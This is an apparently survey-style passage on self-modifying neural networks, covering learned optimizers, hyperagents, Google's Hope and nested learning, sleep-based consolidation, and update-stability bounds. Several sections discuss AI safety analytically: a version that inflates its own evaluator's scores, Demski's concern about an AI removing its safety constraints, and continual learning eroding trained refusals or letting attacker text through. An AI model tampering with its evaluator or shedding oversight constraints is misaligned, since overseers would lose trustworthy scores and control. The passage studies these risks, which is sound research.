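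A feedback loop can amplify damage as well as progress, because a bad teacher harms the optimizers it trains. Metz and colleagues therefore added a selection step based on the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which copies the better members of a group and then varies their settings. About every three hours, the system picked two optimizers at random and compared them on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one, together with the teacher that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a new teacher at random from the group. A good teacher could spread because the optimizers it trained did better in these comparisons, although the system never tested teaching directly.

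The outer loss, the collection of tasks and the selection rule all stayed fixed. Metz and colleagues say they used no hand-designed optimizer at any stage, which is true only if the selection step doesn't count as one. They report no run without selection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the progress depended on it. They also assume that an optimizer that does well on varied tasks will be good at training optimizers. The final comparison with Adam used the same kinds of tasks as the training, so it is weak evidence about performance on other kinds.

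### Doing without an outer optimizer

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, removed the outer optimizer altogether. They begin with a result that may help explain why the self-referential matrix did little better than DeltaNet in several tests. If an outer loop trains the starting values, a large enough network with ordinary memory can do anything a self-referential network can. It can store the other network's weights in its memory and simulate each update. Self-reference matters more when nobody trains the starting values, because a weight that the network cannot change then keeps its random initial value forever. (They concede in a footnote that a network with some fixed random weights might still work.)

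Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with one random network made of three self-referential layers and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a network from a pool, choosing those with higher average reward more often.
2. Run it on the task for 1,000 steps, during which it changes its own weights.
3. Add the changed network to the pool.

The pool has 100 compartments for different levels of performance, each holding the 100 most recent networks at that level. A network can produce different descendants because its actions are partly random. The success-story algorithm, by contrast, follows a single line of changes.

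Kirsch and Schmidhuber first gave the network a choice between two levers, one with a constant reward of 1 and the other with a constant reward of 0. After about 40 rounds, the method found a network that always chose the rewarded lever. Hill climbing, which replaces the network's own changes with random noise and keeps the best result, did equally well. On CartPole, where the network moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that the method selects for good ways of changing as well as good behavior. In a third test, the rewarded lever switched at random intervals, and only networks that received the reward as an input adapted.

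These tasks are very small, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation minimal. They also leave open whether their method is a simple outer optimizer. The method determines which weight changes get more computing time but doesn't calculate the changes itself. The reward, the sampling rule and the network's architecture stay fixed.

Selection of this kind could favor networks that change themselves less. If the task stays the same, a network that already does well may lose its skill if it keeps rewriting itself. The networks in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* can directly control how much their offspring change, because each one generates both the random changes and their size. Each network also generates the weights of a separate controller, whose score on a task determines whether the network survives. The top third of the population survives each round, and each survivor has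 two offspring.

In one test, the researchers reversed the controls of CartPole after 600 generations and restored them after 1,000. The best networks recovered a perfect score after both switches in all ten runs, which none of the five other evolutionary methods managed consistently. The population became more varied soon after each switch. When a population learning to control a four-legged robot made a breakthrough, its variation fell sharply.

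The researchers conclude that the networks learn to reduce their own mutations once they have found a solution worth keeping. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the distance between the networks' weights. That distance would also shrink if one successful network's descendants took over the population, even if each network mutated as much as before.

Some fixed parts of this system are unrelated to scoring. A layer that generated every weight in the network, including its own, would need to produce more numbers than it could hold, so the researchers gave the final layer random weights that never change. They also add a little noise to every offspring, so if a network set its own mutation rate to zero, its offspring would still differ slightly and its descendants could raise the rate again.

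### A fixed level at the top

Adding another level still leaves a fixed one at the top, since the new level would need yet another to improve it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite regress and try to avoid it by merging the levels. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the program, including itself. Both parts rely on a language model whose weights never change.

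Making the rewriting part editable helped considerably. Over five runs, hyperagents reached a median score of 0.710 at predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated robot. When the researchers kept the original rewriting part, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. The zero probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than poor judgment. The improved rewriting part also helped on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. By itself, it raised the score by 0.620 within 50 rounds, compared with 0.100 for the improved task-solving part by itself.

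The agent could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule that picks which program to modify next. That rule gives each program a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $a$ is its score, $m$ is the average of the three best scores, and $n$ is the number of working offspring it already has. A program that scores exactly $m$ and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that scores 0.1 higher but has three offspring gets only 0.18, so the search gives less explored programs a chance. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues let the agent rewrite this rule too. Its versions did better than random choice but no better than the handwritten rule.

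Other recent systems set a similar boundary. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites the code around AI research agents and judges each version by its research results on a fixed budget. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that hyperagents initially accept any new version that completes its evaluation, even if it scores below its parent. A low score only makes a version less likely to be used to produce further versions, so the pressure to improve comes from the evaluator and the selection rule.

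Some researchers would keep such a level fixed on purpose. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work on tiling, proposes assuming instead that the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" general enough for the AI underneath it to become very powerful. The commenter thinks this would make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI ends up with desirable properties. It would also avoid the hardest part of the tiling problem, because the system would never have to approve a replacement for the part that approves changes. Amin's interpreter already works this way, since its proof checker is fixed.

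Suppose a program scores 0.60. Version A does better work and scores 0.65. Version B works no better but changes the evaluator to add 0.10 to every score. Under a fixed evaluator, A wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If each version is scored by its own evaluator, B wins with 0.70, and its descendants inherit the inflated scoring. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent makes this mistake.

The realistic agent judges every version with its current evaluator, which would reject B. But suppose version C scores 0.66 on that evaluator, beating A, and also makes the evaluator slightly more lenient. The system would then judge later versions with the more lenient evaluator. To reject C, it would have to predict which later versions the new evaluator would accept, which it can't learn by testing C's current work. Once the top level can change, short tests are no longer enough, and the system needs some form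 of Vingean reflection. Scores from different generations also stop being comparable. Zhang and colleagues say they keep the evaluator fixed to ensure safety, keep scores comparable and prevent cheating.

A fixed level protects only what it measures, so a disposition that doesn't affect the score can drift. It also doesn't replace the limit on capacity that Wang and colleagues require.

Demski replied to the proposal that he had lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough, so avoiding the Löbian obstacle mattered less to him. He also doubted that anyone could be sure the top level would stay fixed, since a trained network whose algorithm nobody knows might contain an agent with its own views on self-improvement. The commenter answered that good enough guarantees about the whole system would imply that any such agent was too limited to improve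 itself.

Demski argues that designers are effectively in a fight with an AI that would remove its safety constraints given the chance, even if they never plan to give it one. The small networks in the experiments by Metz and colleagues and by Kirsch and Schmidhuber show no sign of representing the rule that selects them, so this worry hardly applies to them. It applies more to hyperagents, which use a capable language model and can read the results of earlier evaluations. Hyperagents can't change their evaluator because it is outside the code they can edit, and the experiments don't test whether they would leave it alone if they could.

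## Nested learning and the Hope architecture

Hope is an experimental language-model architecture from Google Research. Like the self-referential matrix of 2022, it updates its own weights as it processes text, and like the stacks of optimizers, it has several levels that learn at different speeds. Behrouz and colleagues designed it to show what they could build with nested learning, their general way of describing models and the optimizers that train them.

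### Models and optimizers as memories

Nested learning treats each changing part of a system as a learning problem with its own stream of data. It ranks these parts by update frequency, or how often each one changes per unit of time. If a layer reads 1,000 tokens for each step of ordinary training, its fast weights have a frequency of 1,000 and its trained weights a frequency of 1. In this scheme, a Transformer in use has only the two extreme frequencies, zero and infinity. Its feedforward blocks, which store much of what it learned in training, have a frequency of zero because they never change. Its attention has an infinite frequency because it recomputes its output from all the earlier tokens.

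Optimizers fit the same description. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and uses it to move the weights:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\, g_{t+1}, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - m_{t+1}$$

The first equation is also the solution to a small optimization problem:

$$m_{t+1} = \arg\min_m\; -\langle m, g_{t+1}\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert m - m_t\rVert^2$$

The first term favors agreement with the new gradient $g_{t+1}$, and the second penalizes moving far from the old total. Momentum is therefore a memory that stores gradients, just as a fast weight matrix stores tokens. Behrouz and colleagues used this idea to build the M3 optimizer, which keeps two running totals and updates one of them only at intervals. On image models with 24 and 86 million parameters, M3 reached a lower loss than the standard optimizers AdamW and Muon, but it ran more slowly than Muon on language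 models.

This description makes optimizers very common. If momentum solves an optimization problem, then finding many nested optimizers in a model is no evidence that the model searches for ways to reach some objective, as a mesa-optimizer would. Describing an ordinary Transformer this way also doesn't change it. The description is useful mainly because it suggests adding parts with update frequencies between zero and infinity.

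### Self-modifying Titans

The first part of Hope builds on Titans, an earlier Google architecture with a memory that learns during use. Such layers normally use fixed matrices to turn each token into a key, a value and a learning rate. Hope replaces most of these matrices with small two-layer networks, called memories, that also change during use. When a token $x_t$ arrives, the memories produce

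$$\begin{aligned}
k_t &= M_k(x_t), & v_t &= M_v(x_t), & \eta_t &= M_\eta(x_t), & \alpha_t &= M_\alpha(x_t),\\
q_t &= W_q x_t, & o_t &= M_{\text{mem}}(q_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $k_t$ is the key, $v_t$ the value, $\eta_t$ the learning rate and $\alpha_t$ the retention factor, which determines how much old content remains. A fifth memory, $M_{\text{mem}}$, holds the content itself, and the query $q_t$ retrieves the output $o_t$ from it.

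Each memory then makes its own training target by processing the value. Writing $\square$ for any of the five memories,

$$\hat v_{\square,t} = M_{\square,t-1}(v_t)$$

$$M_{\square,t} = M_{\square,t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) - \eta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\square,t-1};\, k_t, \hat v_{\square,t}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(M; k, \hat v) = \lVert M(k) - \hat v\rVert^2$$

The first term of the update fades old content, especially whatever the memory returns for this key. The second moves the memory's response to the key toward the target. All five memories share the key, the learning rate and the retention factor, but each has its own target. If a memory is a single matrix and the key has length 1, looking up the same key after the update gives

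$$(\alpha_t - 2\eta_t)\,M_{\square,t-1}k_t + \eta_t\,\hat v_{\square,t}$$

(This follows Behrouz and colleagues in dropping the constant factor of 2 from the gradient.) Under the delta rule, the old value would keep a share of $1-\eta_t$, but here it loses twice as much because both terms subtract from it.

*Nested Learning* is inconsistent about whether the query projection $W_q$ adapts. Its text describes $W_q$ as the only projection that does not, but its update equation lists the query among the memories, and one of its experiments treats a fixed query as a departure from the full design. The equations above follow the text, as does *VisionHOPE*, which counts five memories. The choice hardly affects performance. In that experiment, fixing the query improved perplexity slightly, from 12.24 to 12.19, but lowered average accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.1% to 57.4%.

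A toy example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how one token changes the way Hope learns. Suppose that the token and the query are both 1, and that the memories produce a key of 1, a value of 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and a retention factor of 1. The content memory multiplies its input by 0.5, so the output is 0.5 and the memory's target is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Its new multiplier is

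$$0.5\,(1 - 0.1) - 0.1\,(0.5 - 1.5) = 0.55$$

The same calculation raises the memory for the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11, so Hope will write more strongly if the token appears again. The retention factor also rises, from 1 to 1.1, so old content would grow instead of fading. *VisionHOPE* controls the step size to keep such updates stable.

Calculating every update in sequence would slow training, which was the main drawback of the 2022 matrix. Hope works in chunks, as Sun and colleagues' layer does, and calculates everything for a chunk from the memories as they stood at the end of the previous one. The content memory uses one chunk length and the other memories use another. This causes a delay, because a token cannot affect how Hope processes the next token in the same chunk.

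Behrouz and colleagues also tested Hope on formal-language tasks, which are artificial problems that require a network to track a changing state. One task is to decide whether a string contains an even number of ones. Hope, the 2022 matrix and an LSTM (an older recurrent network) all scored 100% on every task, but only Hope among these three allows parallel training. A Transformer scored 46.4% on one set of strings in the even-number task and zero on another.

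### The continuum memory system

The output $o_t$ then goes through the continuum memory system, a chain of feedforward blocks:

$$y_t = \text{MLP}^{(f_k)}\big(\cdots \text{MLP}^{(f_1)}(o_t)\big)$$

Block $\ell$ keeps the same weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$ for $C^{(\ell)}$ tokens and then makes one combined update:

$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \sum_{\text{last } C^{(\ell)} \text{ tokens}} \eta^{(\ell)}_t\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(\theta^{(\ell)}; x_t\big)$$

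The loss here is the loss for the model's task, which for a language model is the error in predicting the next token. The memories use a different loss.

If three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, token 700 passes through all three with their current weights, and the model predicts token 701. Once token 701 is known, each block adds the resulting gradient to its running sum. The fastest block applies its sum at token 1,024, the middle block at 2,048 and the slowest at 8,192. Most of the weights are not changing at any moment, which reduces the computation needed.

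| Part of Hope | During use | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection | Fixed | The outer loop |
| Five memories | Change chunk by chunk | The outer loop trains their starting states |
| Feedforward blocks | Change at set intervals | The outer loop, or an existing model |
| Regression loss, update formula and update schedule | Fixed | The designers |

Designers can connect the blocks in different ways. In the nested version, each slower level learns the starting state of the next faster block, which returns to that state at the end of its context. In the sequential version, the slowest level trains the starting states of all the blocks together. A third version runs the blocks side by side and combines their outputs. Behrouz and colleagues also suggest copying the starting weights from an ordinary pretrained model. A block with copied weights behaves almost exactly as it did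 in that model if its internal learning rate is close to zero.

### What the losses reward

The regression loss measures only how closely a memory's response to a key matches the target, so, like the loss in Sun and colleagues' layer, it is not a goal about the world. It can be zero whether the memory has stored "the payment is approved" or "the payment is refused". The memory generates its own target, so a low loss doesn't require the stored content to be true.

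The next-token loss isn't a goal about the world either, but it could change the model's dispositions more directly. A feedforward block that keeps learning from this loss will get better at predicting whatever text the model reads. If a long conversation contained many examples of an assistant giving in to pressure, the updates would tend to make the model predict more giving in, whoever wrote the examples. A language model acts by producing text, so a change in its predictions can change its behavior.

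Safety training would take place in the outer loop, which could store a disposition in any part that it trains. A disposition that depended only on the query projection, which stays fixed after training, could still be affected by changes in the memory that the query reads from. One stored in the starting state of a memory might fade during a long text and return when the memory was reset. One stored in a slow feedforward block would last until the block's updates overwrote it, and the loss could be permanent if the operator kept the updated weights for later sessions. A real disposition may well depend on several parts. If a behavior changed, researchers could look for the cause by restoring one part at a time to its starting state.

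### Do slower blocks bring knowledge back?

Behrouz and colleagues argue that the continuum memory system makes it hard to forget important knowledge. When an update erases something from a faster block, a slower block may still hold it. The knowledge can then return through the faster block's starting state, in what they describe as a loop through time.

For this to work, the slower block must keep the knowledge for longer, which a slower schedule doesn't ensure by itself. The update formula adds up the gradients from every token in the interval, so a block that updates a quarter as often makes steps about four times as large. Suppose that a weight of 1 stores some old knowledge, that new text pulls it toward 0 with a gradient equal to the weight, and that the learning rate is 0.0001. A block that updates every 512 tokens keeps about 95% of the weight at each update:

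$$(1 - 0.0512)^4 \approx 0.81$$

After 2,048 tokens, the faster block has kept 81% of its content. A block that updates every 2,048 tokens keeps everything until then and drops to 80% in one step, so the slower schedule delays the loss without reducing it. To protect its content, the slower block also needs a lower learning rate, or text whose gradients partly cancel out.

How a faster block regains lost knowledge depends on how the blocks are connected. In the nested version, the faster block regularly resets to a starting state that a slower level has learned, so knowledge can return during use. In the sequential version, the starting states improve only if the slowest level keeps training. If that training ends when developers release the model, nothing learned afterwards can return this way. However, the faster block might not need the knowledge back, because every token also passes through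 the slower blocks.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the design in a follow-up paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*. They note that forgetting can still occur when all the blocks update at once. They assume that each interval is a multiple of the next shorter one, so all the blocks update together whenever the slowest one does, which would be every 8,192 tokens in the example. They also write that passing knowledge to slower blocks during use only postpones forgetting, since the model's capacity stays the same. *Nested Learning* also says that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, is not solved in general and is a natural result of limited capacity.

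### Results for learning and language

To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues modified Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the attention layers, made the feedforward blocks update at different intervals, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. These experiments therefore tested the continuum memory system without the self-modifying Titans.

In the first experiment, the models learned to classify text into categories that arrived in stages. The three datasets covered 150 types of request to a digital assistant, 77 types of banking question and 70 Wikipedia topics. On all three, the modified models were more accurate than Llama models that had the same extra training but could learn only from their prompts. The modified models also beat elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InCA,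 which relies on an external learner.

In the second experiment, the models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages new to them, into English. The modified models did at least as well as the ordinary one when they learned each language separately. When the models learned one language after the other, the ordinary model lost almost everything it had gained from the prompt. Adding memory levels reduced this loss, and a model with three extra levels came close to its scores from learning the languages separately. This is good evidence that more levels can reduce forgetting. It doesn't show that knowledge returns from slower blocks to faster ones, because the slower blocks could have produced the better translations themselves.

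The evidence on how slow the slowest block should be is harder to interpret. Behrouz and colleagues report that models did worse on long documents when the "lowest frequency" was higher, and they conclude that a more adaptable long-term memory retains less. But they also report that a lowest frequency of "2K" takes much less computation than one of "512" and performs similarly. That makes sense if the numbers are intervals in tokens, so that 2K means less frequent updates. If "higher" refers to these same numbers, the models with slower updates did worse, and the conclusion about retention would be backward.

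The language tests used complete Hope models trained from scratch, either with about 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens or with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on eight tests of language and common sense.

| Model | Perplexity, 760M | Accuracy, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy, 1.3B |
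|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 24.18 | 50.1% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| DeltaNet | 24.52 | 49.6% | 18.62 | 51.4% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 18.68 | 52.3% | 14.39 | 58.0% |

Hope's accuracy lead over Titans grew from 0.6 percentage points at the smaller model size to 1.2 at the larger, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are tiny by 2026 standards. When parts of Hope were removed or fixed individually, holding the projection that produces values fixed hurt performance most, raising perplexity from 12.24 to 13.90 and lowering accuracy from 58.1% to 55.1%. Removing the continuum memory system raised perplexity to 13.04 and lowered accuracy to 57.3%. Both parts therefore seem to help, and self-modification of the values seems to help more.

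Transformers are still better at finding exact details, because attention can look up details that are lost when text is compressed into weights. On retrieving one of several marked items from a 16,000-token text, a Transformer scored 61.4%, Hope 14.8% and Titans 8.2%. A version of Hope with attention in place of the self-modifying Titans scored 60.8%.

Hope did much better on BABILong, which asks questions about facts scattered through very long texts. After training on the task, Hope still performed well at 10 million tokens, whereas Titans declined rapidly beyond 1 million. GPT-4 and other larger models failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but they had not been trained on the task. Behrouz and colleagues caution that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without such training.

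### Consolidation by "sleep"

*Language Models Need Sleep* adds periods in which the model stops taking in new text and works on what it has already learned. The first stage, memory consolidation, moves knowledge out of a faster block before an update can overwrite it:

1. The system calculates the faster block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
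3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the update behaves like the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that the faster block gained in earlier sleep periods.

The model before the update acts as the teacher and the updated model as the student. Part of the training compares their predictions on text that the student writes. Another part gives the student the beginning of a passage by the teacher and rewards it for continuing the passage with similar words or the same meaning. The old weights in the slower block stay frozen, which protects what they store. The system can include all the extra weights from the start and activate them gradually, so its capacity is still finite.

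Consolidation comes closer to preserving a disposition than anything else in Hope, because the training explicitly penalizes differences between the model and its successor. This protection covers only situations that appear in the text the two models generate. If a model would refuse a dangerous request that never appears in that text, the training does little to preserve the refusal. Consolidation also copies the teacher's faults. If the faster block has learned something harmful from a user, consolidation may move it into a longer-lasting part of the model.

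In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice samples for itself. It also uses randomly chosen parts of its network when writing, to encourage unusual connections. The system selects the samples that would change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A sample earns a reward of 1 if its copy does better on a chosen task and 0 otherwise, and the model learns to write more samples like the successful ones. Unlike the layers that update by formula, this process tests possible successors to the model, but only on the chosen task.

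In one test, models read passages and later answered questions about them without seeing the text. With 200 passages, the original model answered 32% correctly, and SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data, reached 43%. The sleep method reached 46% with four memory levels. Without the practice material from dreaming, it reached only 36%, so that material accounted for most of the gain. On a set of abstract puzzles, a model with 1 billion parameters succeeded 80% of the time with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but the test had only eight tasks, chosen from those a model of that size could solve.

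Gains in mathematics were smaller. Qwen3-8B, an open model, improved from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 68.1% to 69.0% on the 2025 competition. A related method that trains a model on its own outputs scored 76.6% and 67.4%.

### Reproductions, deployment and alignment

Other programmers have rebuilt Hope at a much smaller scale. *HOPE*, by smallhours19, describes a version with 30.6 million parameters that trains in about seven hours on one graphics card. It reads raw bytes instead of tokens and can use information from 6,600 bytes earlier, although its training sequences were only 2,048 bytes long. The programmer also had to add stabilizing measures that *Nested Learning* doesn't mention. *Nested Learning Reproduction* implements the update rules and checks them with software tests, but it doesn't attempt to match the published scores. By default, it fixes the query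 and doesn't train the model through its own updates, which makes it simpler and more stable. These projects show that the mechanism runs, but they don't independently check the results at 1.3 billion parameters.

In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) called Hope a proof of concept and named no product that used it. According to smallhours19, Google has released neither code nor trained weights for it. Google may have used parts of the design in a later model without disclosing it, since companies often keep such details private.

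The experiments in *Nested Learning* and *Language Models Need Sleep* measure prediction, recall, reasoning and the ability to learn new material, but not whether behavior from safety training, such as refusing dangerous requests, survives the updates. A good score for retaining Manchu is weak evidence that it does, because a model could keep a skill while becoming more willing to misuse it.

Behrouz discussed the problem on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked about value drift and pointed out that training a model to write insecure code can worsen its behavior in unrelated areas. He also noted that developers now test a finished model at length before release but could not repeat all those tests after every update. Behrouz had no concrete solution and called continual learning "both an opportunity and a huge threat". A model could learn a user's values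 better over time, but it would also collect a great deal of private information.

Behrouz suggested starting with human feedback and then moving what the model learns from it into slower, longer-lasting parts of the model. This transfer should also filter out bad lessons. Behrouz compared this to a beginner who learns to paint from a poor teacher and can't know this at first. After practice and advice from others, the beginner can decide which lessons to keep.

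The published designs don't include such a filter. In the continuum memory system, a slower block adds up gradients from the same text as a faster one, without checking that text against other sources. Sleep trains the updated model to imitate the earlier one, whether or not the earlier one was right. Behrouz also said a learned learning rate can act as a gate by staying low when a token is surprising but irrelevant. This could block random noise, but Behrouz acknowledged that such methods are not very effective against a determined attacker. An attacker could write text that looks relevant, which the gate would have learned to let through.

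## When self-generated updates grow out of control

Hope's memories produce the keys, values and learning rates for their own updates, so one bad update can make the next one worse. In September 2026, *VisionHOPE* applied Hope's self-modifying rule to images and found it unstable. Without a limit on the size of each update, the numbers in the network grew until training failed.

Their network has the same five memories as Hope, each a plain matrix or a single row of numbers. They left out the continuum memory system because it learns by predicting the next token, which has no natural equivalent in an image. The network divides an image into a grid of tokens and scans it in four directions, forward and backward along the rows and columns. The memories change during each scan and reset for the next image.

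### Each update as a multiplication

Let $M$ be any of the five memories, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\alpha$ the retention factor. Because each memory produces its own target from the value, every term in Hope's update contains the old memory. If $\delta_t = k_t - v_t$ is the gap between the key and the value, the update simplifies to

$$M_t = M_{t-1}T_t, \qquad T_t = \alpha_t I - \eta_t\,(k_t+\delta_t)\,k_t^\top$$

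Each token therefore multiplies the memory by a matrix $T_t$, which the memories helped to produce. All five memories share this matrix, which is why the content, the learning rate and the retention factor all rose by 10% in the toy example for Hope.

A memory can grow if $T_t$ makes some vector longer. Applied to a vector of length 1 that points along the key, $T_t$ gives a vector with a length of at least $\eta_t\lVert k_t\rVert\,\lVert k_t+\delta_t\rVert - \alpha_t$. This exceeds 1 whenever

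$$\eta_t\,\lVert k_t\rVert\,\lVert k_t+\delta_t\rVert > 1+\alpha_t$$

With single numbers in place of vectors, growth is then certain. Suppose that the key is 1, the value is −1, the retention factor is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.9. The gap $\delta$ is 2, so the left side is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ and the right side is 1.95. The multiplier is

$$0.95 - 0.9 \times 3 = -1.75$$

If the key and value stay the same, the memory changes sign with every update and after ten updates is about 269 times its original size. In the full system, the memories that produce the key and value grow too. If the same token appears again and the network rescales the key to length 1, the key becomes −1 and the value becomes 1.75. At the same learning rate and retention factor, the next multiplier is about −2.4.

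The condition is sufficient for growth but not necessary. With a value of 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and the same key and retention factor, the left side is only 0.1, yet the multiplier is 1.05. The target is three times the current response, so raising the response also raises the target.

The two examples grow for different reasons. At a multiplier of −1.75, the update overshoots because the step is too long. *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) treats the ordinary delta rule as an approximation to a continuous process and solves that process exactly, which avoids overshoot. For a key of length 1, this replaces a multiplier of $1-\eta$ with $e^{-\eta}$, which is never negative. A similar solution for Hope's rule would probably prevent the overshoot but would not help in the second example, where the target keeps moving away.

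### The soft cap and the spectral clamp

*VisionHOPE* controls both kinds of growth by shortening the step. It first splits the matrix into a part that retains old content and a part that comes from the self-generated target:

$$A_t = \alpha_t I - \tilde\eta_t k_t k_t^\top, \qquad B_t = -\tilde\eta_t\,\delta_t k_t^\top$$

Here $\tilde\eta_t$ is the step after two limits. The soft cap comes first and, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

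$$\eta^{\text{inj}}_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\lVert\delta_t\rVert}, \qquad \bar\eta_t = \eta^{\text{inj}}_t\Big(1-e^{-\eta_t/\eta^{\text{inj}}_t}\Big)$$

The cap leaves small steps almost unchanged, while large ones approach the limit $\eta^{\text{inj}}_t$ without reaching it. In the example with a multiplier of −1.75, the limit is $0.05/2 = 0.025$, so the cap cuts the step from 0.9 to about 0.025. The multiplier becomes $0.95 - 0.075 = 0.875$, and about 26% of the memory remains after ten updates.

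The spectral clamp then takes the smaller of two numbers:

$$\tilde\eta_t = \min\!\Big(\bar\eta_t,\; \frac{2\alpha_t}{\lVert k_t\rVert^2}\Big)$$

The second number is 1.9 in the example, so the clamp changes nothing.

The proof that memories cannot grow relies on keys having a length of at most 1. The clamp keeps the multiplier of $A_t$ along the key between $-\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_t$, and in every direction at right angles to the key it is exactly $\alpha_t$. So $A_t$ stretches no vector by more than $\alpha_t$. The soft cap ensures that $B_t$ stretches every vector by less than $1-\alpha_t$. Together they stretch it by less than

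$$\alpha_t + (1-\alpha_t) = 1$$

No memory can therefore exceed its starting size. The result also holds when the network works in chunks. In that case, $B_t$ multiplies the memory from the start of the chunk, $M_b$, instead of the latest one:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}A_t + M_bB_t$$

If the latest memory is $M_b$ times a matrix that doesn't lengthen any vector, the next memory has the same form, because the stretch factor is again at most $\alpha_t + (1-\alpha_t) = 1$. The same argument then applies to the next chunk.

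This guarantee limits growth but doesn't prevent loss. For an input at right angles to the current key, each update multiplies the memory's response by the retention factor $\alpha_t$. This factor starts at 0.9 before training. At that value, the response to an input at right angles to ten successive keys falls to 35% of its original size. If the memories that generate the learning rate and retention factor shrank to zero, fixed formulas would return the two values to about 0.017 and 0.9, the designers' initial settings. The network would stay numerically stable but lose what it had learned about how to learn.

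### What the limits did in practice

The researchers tested the limits by changing one part at a time in a model with 22 million parameters. The table shows the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs.

| Change to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| No soft cap | Training fails |
| No spectral clamp | 82.3% |
| Hard limit in place of the soft cap | 81.8% |
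| Soft limit in place of the spectral clamp | 81.9% |
| Keys and values don't adapt within an image | 81.9% |
| Learning rate and retention don't adapt | 82.0% |
| None of these four adapts | 81.7% |

The soft cap is essential, since training failed early without it. The spectral clamp changed only 0.0044% of updates in the full model, so it matters more for the proof than for accuracy. The hard limit affected nearly half of all updates. It cuts every step above the limit to the same length, regardless of the size set by the learning-rate memory, which may explain the lower accuracy.

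Making the keys, values, learning rate and retention self-modifying together raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Updating the memories after every token instead of every 14 tokens raised it by only 0.1 points, while updating every 14 tokens ran 2.86 times as fast.

The full-size models matched or beat their rivals at every size tested. Those processing images at several resolutions scored 84.1%, 85.2% and 85.6% on ImageNet, compared with 84.1%, 85.0% and 85.5% for the best alternatives. Single-resolution models led by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The network also matched or slightly beat the best alternatives at finding objects and labeling every pixel in a scene. Many of these leads are small, but they show that a self-modifying network can compete with established designs once its updates are under control.

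### Growth without self-generated targets

A network can have a similar problem even when its targets come from outside. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 successor to Gated DeltaNet, uses a separate gate for each coordinate of the key to control what it erases. It reads old content along the gated key but subtracts it along the original key. If these directions differ, the subtraction can add content where there was none. Hope's rule has a similar mismatch because it pairs the key with $k+\delta$, which usually points in another direction.

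In *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which every pair of updates enlarges the memory by about 8%, even though each update also applies a 1% decay and nothing new is written. When they trained models with about 1.6 billion parameters on sequences of 65,536 tokens, three of eight runs from scratch failed. They replayed one failure with all new content removed after the first 64 tokens, and the memory still grew.

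Their repair applies the square root of the gate to both the reading and the subtraction, so the directions match. They also reduce new writing when decay is weak. If no value is longer than $V$, the size of the memory after $T$ tokens is at most

$$\sqrt{3T/2}\;V$$

or about 314 times $V$ after 65,536 tokens. In the version without ordinary attention, the repair raised the average score on retrieval from 128,000-token texts from 4.8 to 11.6 out of 100.

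Other designs limit the step size or the weights directly. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) derives a safe upper limit for the step size, which becomes stricter as more parts of the network update at once. *AutoHebb* (2026) proves that the changing weights of a self-modifying network settle if suitable weights exist and the step size is at most $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each item. This does not guarantee that the settled weights give correct answers. Momentum can also cause numerical failures in delta-rule networks with unrestricted coefficients, according to *MDN* (2026). *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) rescales the weights to a fixed length after every update, which stops them from growing but still lets them change direction.

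A change of sign can be useful. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) explains that negative multipliers down to −1 help a network track changing states. For example, a network can record whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones by multiplying a stored number by −1 at each 1. Each multiplication switches the record between odd and even without making the stored number larger.

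### Three kinds of stability

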